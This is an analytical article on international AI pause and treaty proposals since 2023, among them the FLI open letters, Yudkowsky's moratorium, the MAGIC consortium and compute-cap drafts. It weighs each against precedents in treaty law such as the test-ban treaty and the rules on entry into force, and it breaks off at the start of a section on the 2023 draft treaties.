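# International AI pause and treaty proposals since 2023 and their conditions for rival states joining

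## How a treaty's joining rules decide when states are bound

International AI pause proposals are plans for governments to jointly halt or cap the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Campaigners and researchers have published them since March 2023 as open letters, policy plans and full treaty drafts. Some cover AI development above a certain scale, while others cover superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Most call for some kind of moratorium, a ban that lasts until stated conditions hold or a set period ends.

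All of these proposals face the same difficulty. If a country stops AI development on its own, its companies lose sales and research time, its armed forces may lose an edge, and a rival that carries on may build the dangerous system anyway. Waiting for rivals to stop first avoids those losses, but if every country waits, none stops. Treaty drafters address this problem in the joining provisions, which set out who must take part, how they join and what follows if they do not. In nuclear and climate treaties, these provisions have determined whether a ban took effect within months or was still not in force after thirty years.

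### From signature to entry into force

The general rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). A state usually joins a large treaty in two steps. First, its representative signs the text, which for most modern treaties does not yet commit the state to the treaty's terms. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes such a signature as showing willingness to continue the treaty-making process. The state then consents to be bound through a formal act called ratification. The gap between the two steps gives governments time to seek approval at home and pass any laws the treaty calls for, according to a United Nations handbook on treaty clauses. In the United States, that approval requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A state that missed the signing period can usually join by accession, a single step with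 the same legal effect as ratification.

A treaty binds the states that have ratified it only once it enters into force. The Vienna Convention calls a state that has consented to be bound a "contracting State", and calls it a "party" only once the treaty is in force for it. News reports tend to blur this distinction, but a treaty can have well over a hundred ratifications and still have no parties in the strict sense.

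A treaty binds only its parties. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, it creates no obligations for any other state without that state's consent, which Article 35 requires to be express and in writing. The one exception is that a treaty rule can slowly become customary international law, which may bind states that never signed the treaty. If 150 countries ratified an AI pause treaty and one leading AI-developing state did not, the treaty would not bind that state. A state that joins and later leaves is also a non-party.

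Under the convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership has dropped below the number it needed to enter into force, unless its text provides otherwise. A condition on entry into force therefore only has to be met once. It protects a state against committing itself before its rivals do, but gives much less protection against a rival that joins and later withdraws. A state needs a good withdrawal clause to guard against that. If the rival stays in and cheats, Article 60 offers some help. Where one party's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend the treaty for itself.

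### Forms of entry threshold

A treaty's entry threshold is the number or share of ratifications it needs to enter into force. The simplest kind is a fixed number. A 1956 convention against slavery needed two ratifications, and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans developing, testing, possessing and using such weapons, needed fifty. It received the fiftieth in October 2020 and entered into force ninety days later.

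The TPNW has 75 parties and 26 further signatories, together a majority of the world's countries, according to a UN News report in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Its first review conference closed on 4 December 2026 with a political declaration and nine decisions, all adopted by consensus (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). But all nine nuclear-armed states have stayed out, as have NATO's members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection (Democracy Now!, *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty*, 2026). Non-parties hold all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Wide support in a region does not seem to move its nuclear-armed states either. In Asia, Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 33 of 45 states as parties, signatories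 or other supporters, but the region's five nuclear-armed states remain opposed. The treaty's defenders hope that it will stigmatise the weapons over decades. They may be right, but that is different from getting armed rivals to stop at the same time.

Drafters who want particular states in a treaty from the start can include a named-state condition, which means the treaty binds nobody until those states have ratified it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, required ratification by its three depositary governments (the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, which kept the official copies) and by forty other signatories. It took effect in under two years. Those three governments had shaped the text, wanted the treaty, and could keep their own arsenals under it. France and China, the other two nuclear powers of the time, were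 not named in the condition and joined only in 1992.

A weighted-share rule instead requires the ratifying states to account for a set share of the problem, without naming any state. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The Paris Agreement of 2015 needed 55 parties with 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. If a treaty needs a share *s* of some total, any group of states holding more than 1 − *s* can keep it out of force. At 55%, that is any group with more than 45%. The United States had about 36% of the emissions that counted for Kyoto, so when it refused to ratify, about 64% was left and the protocol could still enter into force. Russia had about 17%, and without it the share would have fallen to about 47%. The US refusal therefore gave Russia a veto,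 although the text did not mention one, and the protocol could not enter into force until Russia ratified in late 2004. Paris went faster because the United States and China, with about 38% of the counted emissions between them, joined on the same day in September 2016.

A threshold based on a share also needs a quantity that people can measure and agree on. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals required ratifications representing two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, but it did not define "estimated global consumption". According to the United Nations handbook, the UN Secretary-General, who had to announce the entry into force, waited until information from the parties confirmed that they had reached the threshold. The obvious equivalent in an AI treaty would be a share of the world's AI chips, which would require counting them.

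A few treaties set a date for entry into force instead of requiring that other states join first. A 1949 agreement on customs rules for road traffic, for example, was to enter into force on 1 January 1950. If a treaty has no entry clause, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention requires every state that negotiated it to consent before it enters into force. This is the hardest condition of all, and according to the handbook, no treaty deposited with the UN has ever used it. A state can also halt an activity unconditionally without a treaty. The United States has held no nuclear test explosion since 1992, and for the first years of that halt there was not even a treaty text banning underground tests worldwide.

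| Treaty | Entry threshold | Opened for signature | Entered into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 named governments and 40 others | July 1968 | March 1970 |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 ratifications with two-thirds of 1986 consumption | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, with 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions | March 1998 | February 2005 |
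| Paris Agreement | 55 parties with 55% of world emissions | April 2016 | November 2016 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 50 ratifications | September 2017 | January 2021 |

Some treaties set a high threshold for entry into force but let willing states bypass it. The 2001 agreement on cocoa trade, for example, required ratification by at least five exporting countries with 80% of exports and by importing countries with 60% of imports. If ratifications fell short by a deadline, the willing governments could meet and put the agreement into force among themselves, which they did in 2003. According to the handbook, five of the six cocoa agreements since 1972 had never definitively entered into force. A bypass clause prevents a hold-out (a state whose refusal to join blocks or weakens a treaty) from blocking everyone else, but it gives up the assurance that the high threshold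 was meant to provide.

### The test ban: forty-four names and thirty years

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) is the best-known case in which requiring named states to ratify went wrong. In the text printed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), each party promises not to set off any nuclear explosion, whether to test a weapon or for another purpose, and to prevent such explosions anywhere under its control. Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states in its Annex 2 have ratified. The negotiators listed every state that formally took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the text, and had nuclear power or research reactors according to the IAEA. They meant to include every country with the technical base for a bomb, whether or not it wanted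 to be included.

The conference worked by consensus, and its talks ended in August 1996 without agreement because India blocked it. One of India's objections was to the entry clause, which made its own ratification a condition for the treaty to bind anyone else. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September. This was an unusual route for a disarmament treaty, as explained in *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, the physicians' movement against nuclear war. The treaty still needed India's ratification to take effect, although India had already refused.

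Today 188 states have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 179 have ratified it. It cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 ratify, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine states. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. Some published counts give eight because they leave Russia out. Tonga, the latest state to join, signed and ratified on the same day in July 2026, according to the Dutch government's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* record. Tonga is not in Annex 2, so its ratification did not bring the treaty closer to entering into force.

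Domestic politics explains part of the delay. The US Senate defeated the treaty in 1999, with 51 senators against and 48 in favour. Republican opponents argued that it would hamper the modernisation of the American arsenal and that adversaries would cheat undetected. According to James Lindsay in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively" but never had the votes. Donald Trump's first administration declined to resubmit the treaty, and Joe Biden supported it but did not press the Senate.

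The rest of the delay comes from states waiting for each other. Because 44 states must ratify, each hold-out can point to another. Russia gave the American failure to ratify as its reason for revoking its own ratification, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. Around 2010, the Center argued that there was "no excuse for states like China and India to wait for U.S ratification", and that further ratifications would make the American one easier to get. Indonesia, one of the 44, ratified in 2012 without waiting for the United States, but China and India still have not ratified.

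Article XIV offers a weak remedy for delay. After three years, the states that have ratified may hold a conference to decide, by consensus, on measures to speed up ratification. The clause doesn't allow the conference to remove a state from the list or let willing states go ahead without the others, as the cocoa traders could. Supporting governments can only appeal to the missing states. In a joint statement from about late 2025, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among those states and urged the nine to ratify without further delay.

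The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) is not in force, yet nuclear testing has almost stopped. Of the more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, fewer than twelve took place in the past three decades. North Korea is the only country to have tested this century, most recently in September 2017. The treaty's monitoring network already runs on a provisional basis. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, calls the treaty one of the most successful nonproliferation agreements of the nuclear age and credits it with ending the era of testing. That gives the treaty a little too much credit, since the United States stopped testing four years before it existed. Still, states can keep to a ban that doesn't bind them for a long time, at least when they have hundreds of past tests to draw on, as the United States and Russia do.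 It is much less clear that they would do so for an activity in which the next step might bring a decisive advantage.

Because the treaty has never entered into force, its short-notice on-site inspections are unavailable, and this is starting to matter. In 2026 the United States accused China of a very small test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, and the seismic data are inconclusive. The Arms Control Association points out that an inspection could address such doubts, but that none can take place without the missing ratifications, including those of the United States and China. The halt in testing therefore rests on mutual restraint, which depends on each side believing that the other is complying. In October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary quickly denied any plan for explosions, and none had followed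 by late September 2026.

### Four questions for any proposal

The CTBT's troubles involve several separate issues, one of which is who must join before the treaty binds anyone. According to the United Nations handbook, drafters name states or categories of states to include those with a large stake in the subject from the outset, but such conditions normally delay entry into force. Both the length of the list and the attitudes of the states on it matter. The three governments whose ratification the NPT specifically required wanted the treaty and ratified it quickly, while the CTBT's list of 44 states included open opponents, and that treaty has been stuck since 1996. Open letters and policy plans for an AI pause have no entry clause, but the same question applies to them, because a plan that doesn't address rivals leaves it unclear whether its first supporter should stop alone.

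The second question is what event starts the halt. Under the CTBT, it would be entry into force. Some AI proposals instead use a capability trigger, a rule that the duty to halt starts only when AI systems are judged to have reached a dangerous level. Such a treaty could be in force for years while its members trained ever larger systems without breaking it. When the halt starts would then depend largely on who makes that judgment, and on whether a government with a leading AI company can delay it.

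International law places only a weak default duty on states before a treaty enters into force. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state can easily end this duty, as the United States and Israel did when they notified the UN that they would not become parties to the International Criminal Court statute they had signed. For a state that has already ratified, the duty holds only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed", and after thirty years a government could well argue that the CTBT's has been. It is also unclear what the duty would forbid under an AI treaty. One government could say that a very large training project defeats the purpose of a coming ban, and another that everything is permitted until the ban begins. In a race,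 the period before entry into force may be the most dangerous, since states that expect a cap soon have a reason to speed up their work before it applies. Drafters can do better by writing interim duties into the text. The 1997 treaty against landmines allows a state to declare, when it ratifies, that it will apply the central ban provisionally from then on.

A treaty cannot bind non-parties, but its members can agree on how they will behave towards them. The TPNW does little in this respect beyond obliging its parties to promote universal adherence, a duty that the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026) tracks. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol barred its parties from importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties and later from exporting to them, so states that stayed out lost a market. The equivalent for AI would be restricting access to advanced chips. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention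 limits such pressure by voiding any treaty procured by a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter, but economic harm alone does not put trade measures in that category.

### Training runs and FLOP thresholds

Most of the AI drafts use size to define which training runs they would halt. In a training run, thousands of chips process a huge body of text or other data and repeatedly adjust an AI model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. The size of a run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, each a single addition or multiplication. For language models, a common rule of thumb is six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would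 need about 190 years for this, while 10,000 such chips at full speed would need a week.

A FLOP threshold is a set number of calculations used to train an AI model, above which certain rules apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. A compute cap is stricter because it bans training AI with more than a set number of FLOP. Treaty drafters like these limits because the calculations can be counted before a training run begins, and because the largest runs need big data centres that are hard to hide. But the number of calculations is only a rough measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of calculations, so a fixed cap restrains them less each year. A treaty that relies on a cap therefore has to specify who may lower it and whether rival governments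 must agree.

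## The March 2023 open letter and the first calls for a worldwide moratorium

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the first pause proposal to reach a wide public. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), appeared about a week after the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable language model of the time. The letter called on "all AI labs" to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". The letter did not give a FLOP figure or list any states.

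The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols for advanced AI. Outside experts would audit the protocols, and any system that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Companies could continue to sell and research their existing models. The letter also quoted OpenAI's view that at some point the most advanced projects should agree to limit how fast they increase their computing power. "That point is now," the signatories replied. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. The Institute's page lists 31,810 signatures.

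### Who had to stop, and what if others refused

The letter does not define "key actor". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter's date, describes the call as addressing "a very small pool of actors who possess this capability", meaning the ability to train something larger than GPT-4. In early 2023 that probably meant OpenAI, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, Anthropic, and perhaps a few others. A Chinese company would have counted only if it could train at that level, and the institute did not say whether any could. The group could also change during a pause, because a company that gained this ability in the fifth month would become a key actor then, without having agreed to the pause.

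The letter also left unclear which training runs had to stop. OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so a competitor could not tell from public documents whether its next model would use more. The organisers suggested that computation was a good proxy for a model's power and that a pause could apply to training runs above a threshold, but they did not propose a number.

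The letter is unclear about whether a laboratory should pause if its competitors refuse. The word "immediately" suggests that each laboratory should stop at once, whatever the others do, but the phrase "include all key actors" suggests that the signatories wanted a joint pause, so a laboratory could wait until the rest had agreed. The organisers' answers fit the second reading better. They believed that the laboratories would themselves like a pause but "might feel competitive pressure" to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. This argument only works if all the laboratories commit at about the same time.

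The organisers did not provide a way to reach that point. They could have asked each laboratory for a conditional pledge, such as a promise to stop on the day that four named competitors did. This private version of a named-state condition would not have required a willing laboratory to stop if the others refused, and it would have shown which companies were blocking a pause. Without such pledges, a laboratory that favoured a pause could only stop alone or do nothing.

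A government moratorium would have made voluntary agreement among companies unnecessary, but only within that government's jurisdiction. The signatories did not specify which "governments" they meant or whether those governments had to act together. This omission mattered less in 2023 than it would later, because American companies owned nearly all the leading laboratories. The United States could have halted most frontier training by itself, though it would then have been bound before any rival was.

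### The objection that rivals would catch up

The organisers gave two answers to the question of whether a pause would "allow other countries to catch up". They never mentioned China by name, although most critics had it in mind.

One argument from the letter's organisers was that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. This depends on the size of the lead, which they did not estimate. If the leading laboratories are *L* months ahead and stop for *P* months while a rival continues at the same pace, the lead shrinks to *L* − *P*. An eighteen-month lead would fall to twelve months, but a five-month lead would disappear. This calculation probably overstates the rival's gain, since followers learn a good deal from the leaders' newest models and would have less to copy during a pause. The bigger weakness is that the organisers wrote that the governance work they wanted would "undoubtedly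 take longer than 6 months", and the letter called for a pause of *at least* six. Their argument gives no reassurance about a pause of several years.

They also argued that nobody "wins" by developing powerful systems that may be uncontrollable. Unlike the first answer, this one applies to a pause of any length. It gives both countries a good reason to stop, but it does not show that either can safely stop alone, and it persuades only governments that already believe in the danger.

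The organisers cited a 1970s precedent from biology. Scientists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and then agreed safety rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975. The episode shows that researchers can stop voluntarily and resume under common rules. But Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, opened only in 1976, and most of the scientists who paused worked in universities, whereas the AI companies of 2023 were already competing for customers and investment.

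Some critics doubted that the pause would help even if everyone joined. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) is almost inseparable from research on making them more capable. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, according to the essay, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and spent their time on theory. This objection is stronger against a long pause than against the letter's six-month one, during which researchers could still have studied largely unexplored questions about GPT-4.

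### What the laboratories did afterwards

None of the leading laboratories announced a pause. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter in its first days. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". This gave competitors no reason to hold back, because it was a private business decision that they could not verify and OpenAI had made no promise about how long it would wait.

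In May 2023 many of the leaders who had not signed the pause letter, including Altman, signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reported that the 22-word statement put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not call for a halt to any AI work. The lab leaders' signatures show that disbelief in the danger was not their reason for not pausing, or at least not their only one.

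Elon Musk, who supported the letter, said in June that he had not expected anyone to agree to the pause (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). A month later he announced his own AI company, xAI. By September, no government had imposed a moratorium, and *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (Axios, 2023) found work on advanced AI "still charging ahead". Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, wrote that companies and consumers had sped up their adoption of the technology. Axios did credit the organisers with a longer-term success in making it normal to voice deep fears about AI in public.

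In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a more cautious statement than the 2023 letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing the automated development of AI (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement.

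The signatories acknowledged that no single laboratory can slow down alone without falling behind its competitors, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. This reason would have been familiar in 2023. Rival states face the same situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Experts whom Nolan consulted said the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed checks that a slowdown was happening, and the same rules for every company at the same time. This resembles the second reading of the 2023 letter, with a verifier added.

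In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately, without waiting for Washington. They argued that a coordinated slowdown was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Such a framework would bind companies by agreement, but it would still need a way to deal with a laboratory that declined to join.

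### Yudkowsky's moratorium and the use of force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, had warned about superhuman AI for two decades. He did not sign the March 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. On 29 March he set out his own plan in a TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). He expected that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions would kill everyone on Earth. He thought making such a system safe could easily take thirty years of research, so a six-month pause would not help much.

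Yudkowsky therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) used to train AI models and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient.

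His proposal allowed one country to begin the moratorium before its rivals joined, as long as it made its motives clear. "If the policy starts with the U.S.," he wrote, China must be able to see that the United States is trying to prevent a disaster and is not seeking an advantage. Other countries would join through "immediate multinational agreements to prevent the prohibited activities from moving elsewhere". Without such agreements, companies could avoid a national ban by moving their training to a country without one.

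Yudkowsky proposed using force against countries that stayed outside the agreement. If intelligence showed such a country building a GPU cluster, member states should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He argued that they should fear a violation of the moratorium more than a shooting war, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. When readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, he clarified that he opposed the first use of nuclear weapons. He meant that the allies should carry out a conventional strike even against a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate. He wanted them to announce this well in advance, so that no government would start building a cluster expecting them to back down.

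In the same clarification, he granted that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to declare its intent to strike a non-signatory. But he thought the plan would be impossible if every country on Earth had to sign voluntarily. A coalition prepared to use force, in his view, could go ahead "even if Russia refused to be part of the coalition". A state that refused to sign could therefore neither block the agreement nor remain free to build the AI systems it prohibited.

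Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria and noted that neither attack had led to war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, which is little evidence about a strike on China or Russia. The comparison is also flawed because Iraq and Syria were parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel was not, so neither strike involved treaty members acting against a state that had not joined. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel after the Osirak attack.

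Forum readers also disagreed about whether such strikes would count as enforcing a treaty. One argued that they would not, because Yudkowsky would attack any country building AI above the limit, "whether or not they sign up to the treaty". Another compared the plan to the ban on biological weapons. If a country refused to join that ban and openly built such weapons, this reader expected the ban's members to respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, and to use force only as a last resort. That is a reasonable description of how governments might behave, but the first reader has the better legal case. A treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not joined it, and the UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the authorisation of the Security Council, where China, Russia and the United States each have a veto. A state that signed under threat of airstrikes could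 invoke Article 52 of the Vienna Convention to have its consent declared void.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about probabilities. Suppose unrestrained development has a chance *p* of killing everyone, and the threat of force has a chance *s* of preventing this but adds a chance *n* of nuclear war. Even if nuclear war were as bad as everyone dying, the threat would be worth making whenever *p* × *s* is greater than *n*. If *s* is 0.3, the highest acceptable added risk of nuclear war is about 30% when *p* is 0.99 and 3% when *p* is 0.1. One forum reader, who put the danger from AI at under 20%, accepted that the plan made sense given Yudkowsky's estimate but called it "absolutely insane" given his own.

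Which country refuses to join matters at least as much as these numbers. In Yudkowsky's example, the United States, Britain and China agree on the danger and Russia refuses. Most governments would give great weight to a threat from those three. If China refused instead, the United States would have to threaten a nuclear-armed power with a large AI industry, and the threat would be much more dangerous and less believable. Yudkowsky did not require China to join, but his plan has a far better chance if it does. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan either way. Two of the 2025 treaty drafts also cover action against non-parties and set out more procedure for it.

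### A single laboratory for the world

Later in 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed giving states something to gain by joining. Their paper, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, described an international laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds humans at most valuable work. Member states would ban all other development at that level, but narrower systems, such as those that read medical images, would remain legal.

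The ban would work through two limits on the size of a training run. National authorities would monitor and audit runs above a lower "Frontier Threshold" and prohibit those above a higher "Horizon Threshold" by default. The proposal suggested that cloud-computing companies block training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a strict limit, since the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier would use six times as much, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, or twenty times the limit. The proposal envisaged lowering the limit further as training methods improved.

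Each member state would order cloud companies on its territory to refuse such runs, and members would check one another's enforcement. They would also keep a directory of advanced chips, since a ban on cloud services would not stop someone who owned enough chips.

Hausenloy and colleagues wanted to open membership to every country. They wrote that powerful states "like the U.S. and China" could champion the project together with an initial coalition, but they did not make either state's membership a condition. The coalition would have to make an early, credible promise that all other countries could take part. Members would share the benefits, first scientific and medical discoveries from narrow systems and later also the profits from general ones. States that stayed out, or joined and broke the rules, would face export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment.

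This offer is attractive to a country without a leading AI company, which would give up something it could not have built and get a share of the results and some say over a technology that foreign companies now control. The United States and China would give up much more, because each would have to close its most advanced projects and rely on a laboratory it did not control. The proposal includes no voting rules for members and no procedure for choosing who runs the laboratory. It does suggest a neutral site, with Singapore as an example because of its good relations with both countries.

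States would probably dispute access to the laboratory. The authors acknowledged a trade-off between inclusion and security, and resolved it by proposing broad participation in the moratorium but narrow participation in the research. Staff would need security checks as well as expertise, and the laboratory would vet research before sharing it even with member states. The authors expected states to join anyway, for the economic benefits and added safety. That may be true of most states, but a government that suspects its rival of having more influence over the laboratory would want to see its work. The authors cited the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as evidence that a large project can keep its secrets. It kept them from the public, but Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design.

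The export controls would also affect countries differently. The United States had already restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so China faced part of the penalty for staying out before anyone proposed the consortium. An offer to relax those controls might have been a better incentive, though it would have been hard to reconcile with a plan to keep advanced chips under tight supervision.

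The authors left political feasibility aside but sketched a starting point. The United States and a small group of other countries that oversee most advanced AI development could each impose a national moratorium, and these could form the basis of a treaty. The sketch sets no entry threshold and no date after which the first countries may resume if nobody follows them. In the same month, Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) presented the consortium alongside a global compute cap, which they argued would let the shared laboratory do its research without being drawn into a race. They soon proposed a separate treaty for the cap.

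### The treaty letter of October 2023

On the eve of the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023, a group led by the British forecaster Tolga Bilge published an open letter titled *Urging an International AI Treaty*. The proposed treaty has four core components. Governments would set worldwide limits on the computation used to train any model and lower them over time. They would set up a joint AI safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. They would also provide access to AI models whose abilities stay within estimated safe limits, to reduce the temptation to race. Finally, they would create a commission to monitor compliance.

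None of these components specifies which states must take part. The organisers wanted a treaty that "achieves widespread agreement across the international community", according to their press release, Content Engine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023). Widespread agreement would not guarantee that the leading AI powers joined, since no nuclear-armed state has joined the widely supported ban on nuclear weapons. Individual supporters were more specific. Bilge said that the great powers, "including the United States and China", had to put aside their differences. Yi Zeng, a leading Chinese expert on AI governance who signed the letter, wanted action to start with the major AI powers. These remarks show that supporters saw the problem of getting rival powers to join, but they left it to future negotiators.

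The organisers had asked for a working group at the summit to develop a treaty blueprint, but did not get one. The United States and China both endorsed the summit's closing declaration on AI risks, which did not commit either country to limiting its own AI development.

### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed its 2023 letter with a much shorter one, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted before there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably". It has more than 70,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety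 Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

The two conditions replace the six months of the earlier letter, so the prohibition has no end date and could last for decades if scientists remained divided. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that a consensus exists, or which public has to be persuaded. The Institute also released a poll, limited to the United States, in which 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. If strong support in one country were enough, that country could lift its prohibition while people elsewhere still objected, but it is hard to see how anyone would measure agreement among the public in every country.

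The statement also loosely defines the activity it would prohibit. Its preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The launch press release, listed on the Institute's website as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, sets a lower bar of "most cognitive tasks". A company could not determine from either definition which training runs would be prohibited. A laboratory could say that its next model will fall short of superintelligence, and nobody could prove otherwise until after training.

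The statement does not specify who must join or whom it addresses, whereas the 2023 letter called on laboratories first and governments second. Signatories have described the statement differently. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban", although the word "global" does not appear in its demand. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

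Neither condition for lifting the prohibition depends on what other countries do. If the United States adopted the statement's wording as law and China did not, the American prohibition would stay in place even if a Chinese laboratory came close to superintelligence, because there would still be no scientific consensus on safety. Some signatories might accept that result because they think a second dangerous project would make matters worse. Others presumably signed assuming that every country would stop together. The wording allows both positions, which probably helped the organisers assemble such a broad coalition.

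## The 2023 draft treaties to cap the computing power used in training

By late 2023, campaigners had begun drafting treaties to cap compute. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which is printed in full in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). The paper's current version lists only Miotti, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals, credits both men. Tolga Bilge, who had organised the October treaty letter, proposed a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC). Miotti's paper names TAISC as one of its models, along with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

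### What members would have to ban

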